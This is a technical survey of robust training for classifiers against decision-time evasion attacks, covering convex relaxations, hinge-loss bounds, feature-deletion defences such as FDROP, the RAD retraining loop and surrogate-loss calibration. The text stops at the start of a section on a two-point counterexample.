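# Convex relaxations and surrogate losses for training classifiers that resist decision-time attacks

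## What is being approximated, and why is the exact problem hard?

A classifier is a rule, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each new input to a class. A decision-time attack, also called evasion, alters an input after training, without changing the rule, so that the classifier errs. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, traces research on such attacks to spam, malware and intrusion detection; image classifiers drew much of the interest from about the mid-2010s on. Ideally, a defender would train the classifier that does best against the worst possible attack, but this can be done exactly only on small or special problems, so learners solve an easier problem instead. Convex relaxations bound what the attacker can achieve, and surrogate losses replace the count of errors with a quantity that is easier to minimise.

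A spam filter represents an email as a list of the words it contains, and a spammer whose message it blocks can drop some words, add others and try again. Senders of honest mail have no reason to do this, so only the spam changes in response to the filter. An attacker can change an image classifier's label by shifting the brightness of each pixel by at most a small amount ε, too little for a person to notice.

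Both attackers choose from a perturbation set $U(x)$, which contains all the altered inputs that may replace $x$. For the image, it is the box of all pictures within ε of the original in every pixel. For spam, it might be every email within a budget of word changes, and for a legitimate email it contains only that email. A guarantee over $U(x)$ does not extend to inputs outside it, and these sets are crude. Vorobeychik points out that the usual distance budgets miss real constraints, such as the need for malware to keep working after the change, and that researchers choose a distance more from habit in their field than from any analysis of threats.

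The robust error of a classifier $h$ is the share of inputs for which some point of the perturbation set gets the wrong label:

$$R_U(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,h(z)\neq y\ \text{ for some } z\in U(x)\,\big].$$

One successful alteration is enough to lose the input, however many others fail. Training usually works with a loss $L$ that grows as the classifier's scores get worse, and the robust loss of an example is the largest value $L$ takes over its perturbation set. Robust training then means finding parameters θ that solve

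$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the vector of class scores. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this min-max problem to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, had already written down a close relative for spam, with the maximum replaced by whatever response one expects of the spammer.

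### The tools

The margin is the score of the true class minus that of a rival class. The classifier is correct if this margin is positive for every rival, and the zero-one loss counts an error otherwise. That loss is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient can't guide training, and a surrogate loss is used instead. A common choice is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$ for a margin $m$, which is never less than the zero-one loss and has a nonzero slope when $m < 1$.

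A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is comparatively easy because any local minimum is also a global one. A relaxation replaces a difficult set of possibilities with a larger set that contains it and is easier to work with, usually a convex one. The attacker's best result over the larger set is therefore an upper bound on what he can really achieve.

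Replacing $U(x)$ with its convex hull does not change whether a linear classifier is robust. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) observe in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* that a linear classifier that is correct on all of $U(x)$ is also correct on its convex hull, because the region where it gives the correct label is convex. This does not hold for neural networks in general, and for them a relaxation can make the bound less accurate.

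Weak duality produces bounds with little computation. Suppose the attacker maximises $3a+2b$ subject to $a+b\le 4$, $a\le 2$ and $a,b\ge 0$. Three times the first constraint gives $3a+2b\le 3a+3b\le 12$. Twice the first plus the second gives $3a+2b\le 10$, which the attacker attains at $a=b=2$. Multipliers of this kind form a feasible point of the dual problem, and every feasible point gives a valid bound, though it may be loose. A training procedure can therefore stop searching for multipliers early and still have a valid bound.

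The networks are mostly ReLU networks. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum $s$ of the previous layer's values and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=\max(0,s)$, which is $s$ if $s$ is positive (the unit is active) and zero otherwise.

### Hard already for a linear classifier

A linear classifier, or halfspace, labels $x$ by the sign of a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. The worst attack is easy to compute, because it shifts each feature in the direction that favors the wrong label, and a short formula gives the effect on the sum. Choosing $w$ is hard when no halfspace classifies every example correctly, because the learner must decide which examples to get wrong, and the number of possible choices grows rapidly with the number of examples.

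Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) prove this for halfspaces in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*. "Agnostic" means that the labels may disagree with every halfspace, and "proper" means that the learner must output a halfspace. Features lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker may move each by up to 0.5. In this setting, no polynomial-time proper learner can guarantee a robust error within any constant factor of the best halfspace's (plus a small slack), unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The proof starts from an older hardness result with no attacker. It gives every example an extra feature equal to its label, and adds many copies of a single example to keep the halfspace's weight on that feature to at most half the total. The attacker's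 shift then cancels any help from the extra feature, which leaves the original hard problem.

A shortage of data plays no part in this. Montasser and colleagues recall that for perturbation sets such as these boxes, a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features is enough for the training robust error to track the true one. The obstacle is computing time, and it has limits:

- If some halfspace is right on the whole perturbation set of every training example, Montasser and colleagues find one in polynomial time, given an efficient routine that tests whether a point lies in the set and otherwise separates the two.
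- They also have an efficient algorithm for labels that flip at random, under any of the usual distance budgets.
- Diakonikolas and colleagues get past their own theorem by asking for slightly less. If the learned halfspace need only resist a perturbation set shrunk by a tenth, and may have 1.1 times the best robust error, the running time is polynomial for any fixed attack size γ.

The last of these helps less than it seems to, because for per-feature attacks the time grows like $d^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ with $d$ features, so the exponent is of order 100 when γ = 0.1. Diakonikolas and colleagues also show, under a stronger complexity assumption and for a small enough shrinkage, that no proper learner can do substantially better. They leave open whether learners that can output something other than a halfspace could be much faster.

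### Hard for the attacker of a network

With a ReLU network, even evaluating the robust loss of one example is hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, claimed that it is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP) to decide whether some input in a given range drives a ReLU network's output into a given range. That is the attacker's question. Their argument encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with entries $q_1,q_2,q_3$, the expression

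$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Add these up over $n$ clauses, and the network outputs $n$ exactly when every clause holds. Anyone who could always find the worst input could therefore solve 3-SAT.

Katz and colleagues' proof had gaps in both halves. To restrict real inputs between 0 and 1 to the two endpoints, it required $\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and ε. Both terms are zero at $x=\tfrac12$, so that value also meets the condition. Requiring the sum to equal ε would have forced $x$ to be 0 or 1. The other half of the proof didn't limit how many digits a successful input might need. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired both halves. The original claim holds, and the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, a single output, and weights that take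 only three values.

Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible on-off patterns, which can be as high as $2^n$ for $n$ ReLU units. Fixing which units are active makes the network linear, and the remaining problem can be solved with a linear program. The whole problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU units is bounded. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that with no ReLU units, every such verification question is a linear program.

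Even approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. So no fast relaxation can have a fixed quality guarantee for all networks unless P = NP. Exact verification also remains hard under small random changes to the weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds random noise of size $2^{-11}$ to every weight of a one-hidden-layer network and shows that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such networks.

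These results all concern the worst-case network, and Soltanalian explicitly declines to claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues ran their solver on 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its nested case distinctions never came close to 300 levels deep. But the running time depended heavily on the size of the perturbation set. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1.

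Branch and bound is now the usual way to get exact answers. It computes a relaxed lower bound on the margin and stops if that bound is positive. Otherwise it splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit active and one with it inactive, and bounds each case, splitting again as needed until it has proved every case or found a successful attack. For example, let the input $x$ range from −1 to 1 and let the margin be $1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The two units always sum to $|x|$, so the true worst margin is 0.5 and no attack works. A crude relaxation treats the units as independent, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Their sum could then reach 2, which gives a bound of −0.5, too low to rule out an attack. Splitting at zero tightens the bound. For $x\ge 0$ the second unit is off and the first is at most 1, so the bound rises to 0.5. The case $x\le 0$ is symmetric, so one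 split completes the proof. Real networks can need many splits, and Kaulen and colleagues report that difficult cases often cannot be solved within any reasonable computing budget.

### A chain of inequalities and three gaps

Training needs the worst case for every example at every step, so it makes do with estimates from below or above. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets them side by side:

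$$L\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in U(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\ \le\ L\big(-\underline{z},y\big).$$

The left-hand term is the loss at $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$, an input that some attack algorithm found. The middle term is the robust loss. The right-hand term is the loss computed with $\underline{z}$, a vector of lower bounds on the margins from a relaxation, in place of the real margins. The right-hand inequality requires a loss that depends only on differences between scores and rises with the scores of wrong classes. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for networks, meets both conditions. In the toy network, suppose an attack stops early at $x=0.6$, where the margin is 0.9. The hinge losses, from left to right, are then 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5.

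Adversarial training minimises the lower bound at the left end by repeatedly finding attacks on the current classifier and updating the weights on them. For networks, the attack is usually projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that increase the loss and projects back onto the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. The lower bound can fall because the classifier has improved or because the attack has become worse at finding its mistakes, and one cannot tell which from the training loss alone. Networks trained this way resist the attacks used in training, often well, but Kaulen and colleagues caution that stronger attacks may defeat them.

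Li and colleagues prove that retraining on attacks until no new ones turn up minimises an *upper* bound on the best achievable adversarial risk. This does not contradict the previous point, because they measure that risk against the attack algorithm used in training. They concede that the result no longer applies if real attackers find better attacks.

Certified training minimises the right end. If $\underline{z}$ is positive for every rival class, no point in the perturbation set can fool the classifier on that input. However, the bound may fail to certify a robust classifier, as it did with the toy network.

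The bound gap is one of three separate shortfalls that can keep a trained classifier from the ideal one. It is the difference, for a fixed classifier, between the relaxed worst case and the true one. Running branch and bound to completion finds the true worst case and so gives the exact gap. When that takes too long, the difference between the relaxed bound and the worst case found by the strongest known attack gives an upper limit on the gap.

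The loss gap is the excess robust error of a classifier that minimises the surrogate loss instead of the zero-one loss. It can be positive even when the attacker's maximum is computed exactly, and it can be measured only on problems simple enough that the best possible robust error is known.

The remaining gap, the optimisation gap, is between the classifier that gradient training finds and the best one for the same objective. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites a proof that training ReLU networks is complete for a class at least as hard as NP, so we should not expect this gap to vanish in general. One can measure it on a small instance by finding the global optimum. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the Enron email data with 30 binary features, where retraining did almost as well as a mixed-integer program that optimises against the attacker directly.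 The two methods minimise somewhat different objectives, so the comparison does not measure the gap exactly, and the mixed-integer program could not handle more than about 30 features.

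## How are linear classifiers trained against a worst-case attacker?

Training a robust halfspace is hard when the goal is to minimise the number of errors. Minimising the hinge loss instead can leave a loss gap, but it makes the training problem convex for any perturbation set. This is because the hinge loss for each altered input is convex in the weights, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The learner still has to find the worst altered input for every example, and how hard that is depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

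### A budget for each feature

Let the labels be +1 and −1, and take $y(w\cdot x+b)$ as the margin. If the attacker may shift each feature by at most ε, a change δ adds $y\sum_j w_j\delta_j$ to the margin. The term for feature $j$ is lowest, at $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, when $\delta_j=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. Shifting one feature does not restrict the others, so the attacker reaches all these minima at once and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ for short. The hinge loss grows as the margin falls, so

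$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ \max\big(0,\,1-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big)=\max\big(0,\ 1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

With $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, a positive example at $(1,\,0.5)$ has a margin of 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the attacker moves it to $(0.8,\,0.7)$. The margin drops to 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, which matches the formula's $1-1.5+0.2\times3$.

The formula is exact, so the bound gap is zero. It is also piecewise linear and convex in $w$ and $b$, so a linear program finds the best weights and there is no optimisation gap either. Limiting the attack by a different norm changes only the penalty, which is ε times the dual norm of $w$. For example, if the attacker may move $x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the penalty is ε times the Euclidean length of $w$. If the absolute changes to all features may total at most ε, the penalty is ε times the largest $|w_j|$.

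### Robustness and regularisation

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a regulariser, a penalty on large weights that discourages fitting accidents of the training data. The worst-case formula looks much like it, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence between regularised SVMs and a robust problem. In the form given in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), the problem

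$$\min_{w,b}\ \lambda\|w\|+\sum_m\big[1-y_m(w\cdot x_m-b)\big]_+$$

is equivalent to

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_m\|\delta_m\|^*\le\lambda}\ \sum_m\big[1-y_m(w\cdot(x_m-\delta_m)-b)\big]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ means the larger of zero and the bracket, and $\|\cdot\|^*$ is the dual norm.

Each unit of the attacker's budget λ raises an example's hinge loss by at most $\|w\|$, and by exactly that much if the example's margin is already 1 or less. He therefore uses all of λ on one such example, which adds $\lambda\|w\|$ to the total loss. This requires an example with a margin of at most 1, which always exists if no hyperplane separates the training data, because every classifier then misclassifies at least one example.

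On separable data, the regularised and robust problems can differ. For example, let a positive example lie at 1 and a negative one at −1 on a line, with λ = 0.5 and $b=0$. The regularised objective has its minimum, 0.5, at $w=1$. The robust loss is zero for any $w \ge 2$, because both margins are then at least 2 and the attacker can't push either below 1. The solutions to both problems classify every point the same way here.

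The attacker in this theorem also differs from a decision-time attacker because he has one budget for the whole training set, whereas a spammer can use his full budget on every email. With a budget per example, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is inside each hinge. It drops out for any example whose margin exceeds $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ and counts once for each of the others, so the effective strength of the penalty depends on how many examples lie near the boundary, which changes with $w$. Tuning the λ of an ordinary SVM is therefore not a substitute for robust training in general. Xu and colleagues instead took their result to show that robustness explains why regularised SVMs do well on new data.

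### Deleting features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, wanted a more specific defence than a general penalty on weights. Their attacker may set up to $K$ features of each input to zero, as a spammer does by dropping telltale words. Feature $j$ contributes $c_j=y\,w_j x_j$ to the margin, and deleting it removes that amount. The worst attack deletes the $K$ largest contributions, which can be found by sorting. The choice of features depends on $w$, so training requires an expression for the lost margin that fits into an optimisation over $w$.

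Let $\alpha_j$ be 1 if the attacker deletes feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, and then allow fractions:

$$s=\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_j\alpha_j c_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_j\le1,\ \ \sum_j\alpha_j=K.$$

Allowing fractions does not change the optimal value, so the relaxation has no bound gap. The linear program has an optimal solution at a vertex, and with $d$ features a vertex has $d$ independent constraints that hold with equality. One of these fixes the sum, so at least $d-1$ of the $\alpha_j$ are 0 or 1. The remaining one equals $K$ minus a whole number, so it is a whole number too.

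The attacker's objective multiplies his unknowns $\alpha$ by the learner's unknowns $w$, and he maximises while the learner minimises. Taking the dual of the attacker's program removes both difficulties:

$$s=\min_{z,v}\ Kz+\sum_j v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j\ge c_j,\ \ v_j\ge0.$$

Here $z$ acts as a threshold, and $v_j$ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. For contributions 5, 3 and 1 with $K=2$, setting $z=3$ gives $2\times3+2=8$, the sum of the two largest. Any other $z$ gives at least 8, so a poor choice can only overstate the damage. Now everyone minimises, and Globerson and Roweis merge the two problems into one quadratic program, which they call FDROP:

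$$\min\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\big[1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+t_i\big]_+$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\qquad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_i x_{ij}w_j,\qquad v_{ij}\ge0.$$

The description lets the attacker delete up to $K$ features, but the program requires exactly $K$ deletions. Allowing fewer would require the constraint $\sum_j\alpha_j\le K$, which adds the condition $z\ge0$ to the dual. With equality, an attacker who has fewer than $K$ useful deletions must also delete features that help him. This hardly matters for text, since most words are absent from any one email and deleting them changes nothing.

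The program has on the order of $nd$ variables for $n$ examples and $d$ features, compared with $n+d$ for an ordinary SVM, and Globerson and Roweis put its practical limit at about a thousand examples and a thousand features. With Teo and Smola, they removed that limit in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). Their method finds the worst deletions for the current weights and uses them to construct a plane that touches the total loss from below. It then chooses new weights that minimise the regulariser plus the maximum of all the planes so far. The minimum of this simpler problem is a lower bound on the true optimum, and the true objective at the current weights is an upper bound. The learner stops when the difference between these bounds is small enough, usually after a few hundred rounds at most. The method is similar to adversarial training,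 but it computes the attack exactly and its objective is convex.

A weaker attacker can be harder to train against. If the attacker must delete the same $K$ features from every example, the worst-case loss is still convex in $w$, but the worst deletion can no longer be found separately for each example. Finding it means maximising a sum of hinge functions. Globerson and Roweis knew of no more efficient way to do this than trying every set of $K$ features, and they often needed a $K$ of about 10 in their experiments.

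#### What the experiments tested

Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers on twelve pairs of handwritten digits that a plain SVM had difficulty separating, such as 4 and 9, using 50 training images of each digit. They then deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. As they deleted more pixels, FDROP's error rose less than the SVM's. Deleting the pixels that a worst-case attacker would choose made the images resemble the other digit in the pair. For example, an altered "five" looked much like a "three".

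The test deletions were random, though, so the experiment did not measure robust error. The learner also chose $K$ on held-out images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test images, so $K$ was tuned to the amount of deletion at test time. For 4 against 7 with 50 random deletions, the best $K$ was about 25. A $K$ smaller than the number of random deletions is enough because worst-case deletions do more harm per pixel than random ones.

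On two spam collections, again with only 50 training examples, FDROP did better than the SVM even before any words were deleted. On the authors' own mail, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deletions, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. The *Dataset Shift* chapter reports a larger test, with 4,000 training emails from one inbox, 7,500 test emails from three others and a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The SVM classified 77.20% of the test emails correctly, and FDROP, with $K=14$, classified 86.63% correctly. The gain came from spreading the weight over more words when the mail itself had changed. It is not evidence about attackers, because nobody had altered the test emails.

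### When some features cost more to delete

Some features are usually harder to remove than others. In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) give each feature a value and let the attacker delete any set whose total value stays within a budget. Finding the most damaging set is now a knapsack problem, which sorting features by damage no longer solves. Allowing fractional deletions turns this into a linear program again, but now they can do more damage than deleting only whole features.

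Suppose three features contribute 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 to a margin of 2.2, and deleting them uses 3, 2 and 2 units of an attacker's budget of 4. The attacker can delete the first feature, which reduces the margin by 1.0, or the other two, which reduces it by 1.2, but deleting the first and another would exceed the budget. The true worst-case margin is therefore 1.0, and the hinge loss is zero. The relaxed problem allows partial deletions, so the attacker starts with the feature that reduces the margin most per unit of budget. He deletes all of the first feature and uses the remaining unit to delete half of another. This reduces the margin by 1.3, to 0.9, and the hinge loss is 0.1. Training on the relaxed problem therefore penalizes the classifier for an attack that can't happen, since a real attacker can't delete half a feature.

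The relaxation's error is at most one feature's contribution. If an optimal solution partly deletes two features, the attacker can shift budget from the one that yields less damage per unit of budget to the other until one of them reaches 0 or 1. This keeps total spending the same and does not reduce the damage, so some optimal solution has at most one partly deleted feature. Dropping that partial deletion leaves an attack within the budget.

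From this, Dekel and colleagues derive a bound for the whole training problem. They limit every weight to at most $C$ in size and scale the inputs to length at most 1. The best average loss in the relaxed program then exceeds the best in the exact program by at most $C$. If every feature is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number, these two losses are equal, as they are for Globerson and Roweis. The conference version, *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008), has a margin target γ in place of 1 and a gap of at most $C/\gamma$. The bound is informative only if $C$ is well below the target margin, which requires many features that carry overlapping information. Their program differs from the example in requiring a larger margin when the attacker deletes less.

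The cap on individual weights and the $\|w\|_1$ penalty protect against different attacks, so neither kind of classifier is robust in general. The penalty tends to produce a few large weights and many zeros. Dekel and colleagues argue that such sparse classifiers are fragile, and this is true when the attacker deletes features, because losing one important feature can ruin the prediction. When the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε, he gains from every nonzero weight, so the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which the penalty keeps small.

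One of their synthetic tests shows the fragility. They took 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and added two features that were copies of the resulting label. An SVM made no errors when one copy was missing at test time, but its error was 0.477, almost chance, when both were missing. With the copies marked as valuable and a budget large enough to cover both, their program had an error of 0.22, close to the best possible.

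On real data, they simulated an attacker who greedily deletes the features that do the most damage per unit of value. This attacker may miss the best deletion, so the measured error can understate the robust error. Their methods matched FDROP on breast-cancer and spam data and beat it on two sets of digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. The advantage on digits depends on their choice to value each pixel by how much it reveals about the label, which limits how many informative pixels the attacker can delete. When all pixels in the larger digit set had equal value, even a small budget "completely devastate[d]" every classifier they tried, including their own.

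### Attackers who move only the malicious examples

In fraud and spam detection, attackers change only the malicious examples. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) therefore keep the innocuous examples fixed and use one of two models of how an attacker can change the malicious ones. Both models limit the change to each feature separately, so the worst attack again has a simple form.

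Their free-range attacker can move feature $j$ towards either end of its observed range, by up to a fraction $C_f$ of the distance. For a malicious example $x$, the damage to the margin is

$$C_f\sum_j\max\big(w_j(x_j-x_j^{\min}),\ -w_j(x_j^{\max}-x_j)\big).$$

Zhou and colleagues derive an equivalent expression from the dual, which splits each weight into a positive and a negative part. Like Globerson and Roweis, they then put the expression into the SVM's optimization problem.

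At $C_f=1$ this attacker is too strong for any linear classifier. He can set every feature to the most innocent value in its range, which gives every malicious example the lowest score in the box of feature ranges. A classifier that still flags these examples must also flag every innocuous example in the box. Smaller values of $C_f$ weaken this effect but don't remove it, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the optimal solution can be far too pessimistic when real attacks are mild.

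The restrained attacker moves each feature only towards a target $x^t$, such as the average innocuous example, because a fraudulent purchase that looks entirely ordinary earns little. The largest share of the distance he may cover is

$$C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x^t_j-x_j|}{|x_j|+|x^t_j|}\right),$$

where $C_\xi$ and $C_\delta$ lie between 0 and 1. With both at 1, a feature at 2 with a target of 6 may move halfway, to 4, and a feature at 5 may cover ten elevenths of the way to 6. A feature with the opposite sign from its target may not move at all. That last rule depends on where one happens to put zero, so the model is sensitive to how the data are scaled.

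Zhou and colleagues tested both versions by moving malicious test examples towards randomly chosen innocuous ones, an attack chosen to fit neither version's attack model. They report that the classifier trained against the restrained attacker was more robust overall across a wide range of attack strengths.

### How far the dual goes

All these programs depend on describing the attacker's choice as a linear program. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani, 2013) extends this approach to linked objects such as web pages, where a page's label depends partly on its neighbours' labels. The attacker may change a fixed number of yes-or-no attributes across the whole network. The attacker's program then contains products of attributes and labels, which Torkamani replaces with new variables and linear constraints. With two classes and non-negative weights, the resulting linear program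 still has a whole-number optimum, so its dual gives one exact quadratic program for training. This guarantee does not cover three or more classes, where the relaxation may overstate the damage.

Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Smola do not use a linear program. As the *Dataset Shift* chapter describes it, they consider the set of all permitted versions of an input and measure the margin at the worst one. The hinge loss at that point is a convex upper bound on the zero-one loss over the whole set. The set can take any form, including a discrete set of small rotations of a digit, provided that a fast routine can find its worst point. They train the classifier with the same method as before, which approximates the objective from below with planes. They applied this approach to an attacker who scales word counts up or down within limits instead of deleting words, and their classifier did better on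 a spam task than both FDROP and an SVM.

### Attackers who weigh the cost

So far the attacker has wanted exactly what the learner fears, the largest loss. A spammer has his own aims. He wants his message delivered, prefers to change it little, and gains nothing from changes that leave it blocked. Li and colleagues describe him as minimising

$$\min\{0,f(x)\}+c(x,x_i),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score, positive for spam, and $c$ is the cost of turning the original message $x_i$ into $x$. Now the dual no longer merges the two problems, because the attacker and the learner optimise different things. The learner has to minimise his loss subject to the condition that the attacker responds optimally.

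Li and Vorobeychik solved this problem in 2014 for the hinge loss with an $\|w\|_1$ penalty. They wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and added constraints for possible attacks only as needed. The method handles a general class of attackers, but it is limited to 10 to 30 features, and a realistic spam filter uses thousands.

The later method first simplifies the attacker's objective, which is not convex because it has a kink where the message gets through. Li and colleagues replace it with $f(x)+c(x,x_i)$, which is never smaller, since $\min\{0,f\}\le f$. For a linear classifier, real-valued features and a convex cost, minimising the new objective is a convex problem with a single solution. When an attack is worthwhile, the attacker's true optimum also minimises the new objective, because $f$ is negative there, which makes the two objectives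 equal at that point, and the new one is nowhere lower than the old one.

The procedure of Li and colleagues can alter a message even when no attack is worthwhile, although they state that it leaves the message unchanged in that case. Suppose $f(x)=x$, the message starts at $x_i=1$, and the cost is $0.4(x-1)^2$. The convex problem has its minimum at $x=-0.25$, and the procedure returns this point because the filter would let it through. But the attacker's total there is $-0.25+0.625=0.375$, while doing nothing gives 0. The learner therefore trains against an attack that a rational spammer would not make. This error is conservative, and checking whether the total is below zero would prevent it.

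#### Retraining and its guarantee

Li and colleagues' training loop, RAD, fits a classifier to the data, computes the attacker's best response for each malicious example, adds any new responses to the data and fits the classifier again. It stops when a round produces no new responses, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. RAD doesn't require changes to the learning algorithm.

This procedure minimises an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk. When the loop stops, the training set already contains every malicious example's response to the final classifier. The final training loss is a sum of non-negative terms that includes the loss on each of those responses. The classifier's adversarial risk counts only those responses, the innocuous examples and the regulariser, so it can't be larger than the training loss. The optimal risk is no larger than this classifier's risk,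 so the training loss bounds it too. The proof fails if the learner removes old attacks or gives them less weight to restore the balance between spam and honest mail. The proof also doesn't show how loose the bound is, since attacks on earlier classifiers stay in the sum even if the final classifier would never face them.

The guarantee also lapses if the attack routine, or oracle, misses the real attacker's best response, because the training set may then lack it. With yes-or-no features or a neural network, Li and colleagues use a local search that improves one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from several points, and this can get stuck. For the zero-one loss they repair the guarantee by adding a correction. If the search misses the best attack with probability $p_L$ and there are $B$ malicious examples, the bound holds with probability at least $1-p$ once one adds

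$$Bp_L+\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\ln^2p-8Bp_L\ln p}-\ln p\Big)$$

errors. For 1,000 malicious examples, a 1% failure rate and $p=0.05$, that comes to about 19 errors. The catch is $p_L$, which one can't know without knowing the best attacks. Li and colleagues found in experiments that it fell quickly with more restarts.

#### Enron and beyond

In the Enron comparison with the mixed-integer program, Li and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged mail that is spam, and varied the attacker's penalty for making changes. Retraining came closest to the program's score once that penalty was appreciable, and it ran much faster. A plain SVM was far easier to evade. The comparison used only thirty features, however, and nobody can repeat it at the sizes where retraining is most useful.

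With 2,000 word frequencies as features, retrained logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks kept their accuracy almost regardless of the attacker's costs. In these tests the simulated attacker mostly solved the same problem the learner had trained on, which favours the defence. Retraining also remained effective when the learner had assumed the wrong cost function, such as an exponential cost when the attacker's was quadratic. On unaltered images of handwritten digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the standard ones.

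In an earlier experiment, volunteers had rewritten ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM filter. Li and colleagues retrained a filter on a statistical model of the volunteers' behaviour, and it caught more of their rewrites than the standard filter did. The volunteers were also much less effective than the optimised attacks. Ten emails are too few to say by how much, but the result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' warning that training against the strongest conceivable attacker can prepare a filter for attacks that rarely occur.

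## Which surrogate losses lead to the right robust classifier?

A learner can compute and minimise the robust hinge loss of a linear classifier exactly, but doing so can still leave a loss gap. Even if a learner could do the same for every classifier and had unlimited data, convex losses such as the hinge and cross-entropy could still leave a loss gap on some distributions.

The labels are again +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts +1 when its score $f(x)$ is positive. A loss φ is a continuous function of the margin $yf(x)$ that never increases as the margin grows and approaches zero for large margins. The robust risk is the average robust loss over the data.

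### Calibration and consistency

Without an attacker, take an input where a share η of the examples is positive. A score α then has the average loss

$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

The lowest possible error at this input is the smaller of η and 1−η, and any score on the side of the majority label attains it. A loss is calibrated if, for every η, scores that bring $C_\phi$ towards its minimum also bring the error towards its minimum. A loss is consistent if the same holds for whole classifiers, meaning that whenever the risk of a sequence $f_1,f_2,\dots$ approaches its lowest possible value, the error approaches its own lowest possible value. The definition uses sequences because training only gets close to a minimum, and some losses have no minimum. For instance, if every example at an input is positive, the logistic loss keeps falling as the score grows.

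Calibration is much easier to check than consistency, since it concerns a function of two numbers. In ordinary classification, the two are equivalent for continuous losses when the learner may use any function, a standard result that Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues recall in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022). The equivalence holds because the learner can choose the score at each input without affecting the score at any other, so the total risk is lowest when $C_\phi$ is lowest at almost every input. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero has both properties exactly when its slope there is negative, as it is for the hinge and logistic losses.

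This argument fails under attack, because the score at one point affects every example whose perturbation set contains that point. One can still define calibration for a single input $x$ by letting $f$ vary freely over the perturbation set of $x$. Meunier and colleagues observe that a function that is constant on this set does as well as if there were no attacker. But neighbouring sets overlap, and the function that is best for $x$ may be bad for a nearby input, so the learner can no longer build the best classifier by choosing the best score at each input separately. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but whether it is sufficient must be proved separately.

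### A counterexample with two points

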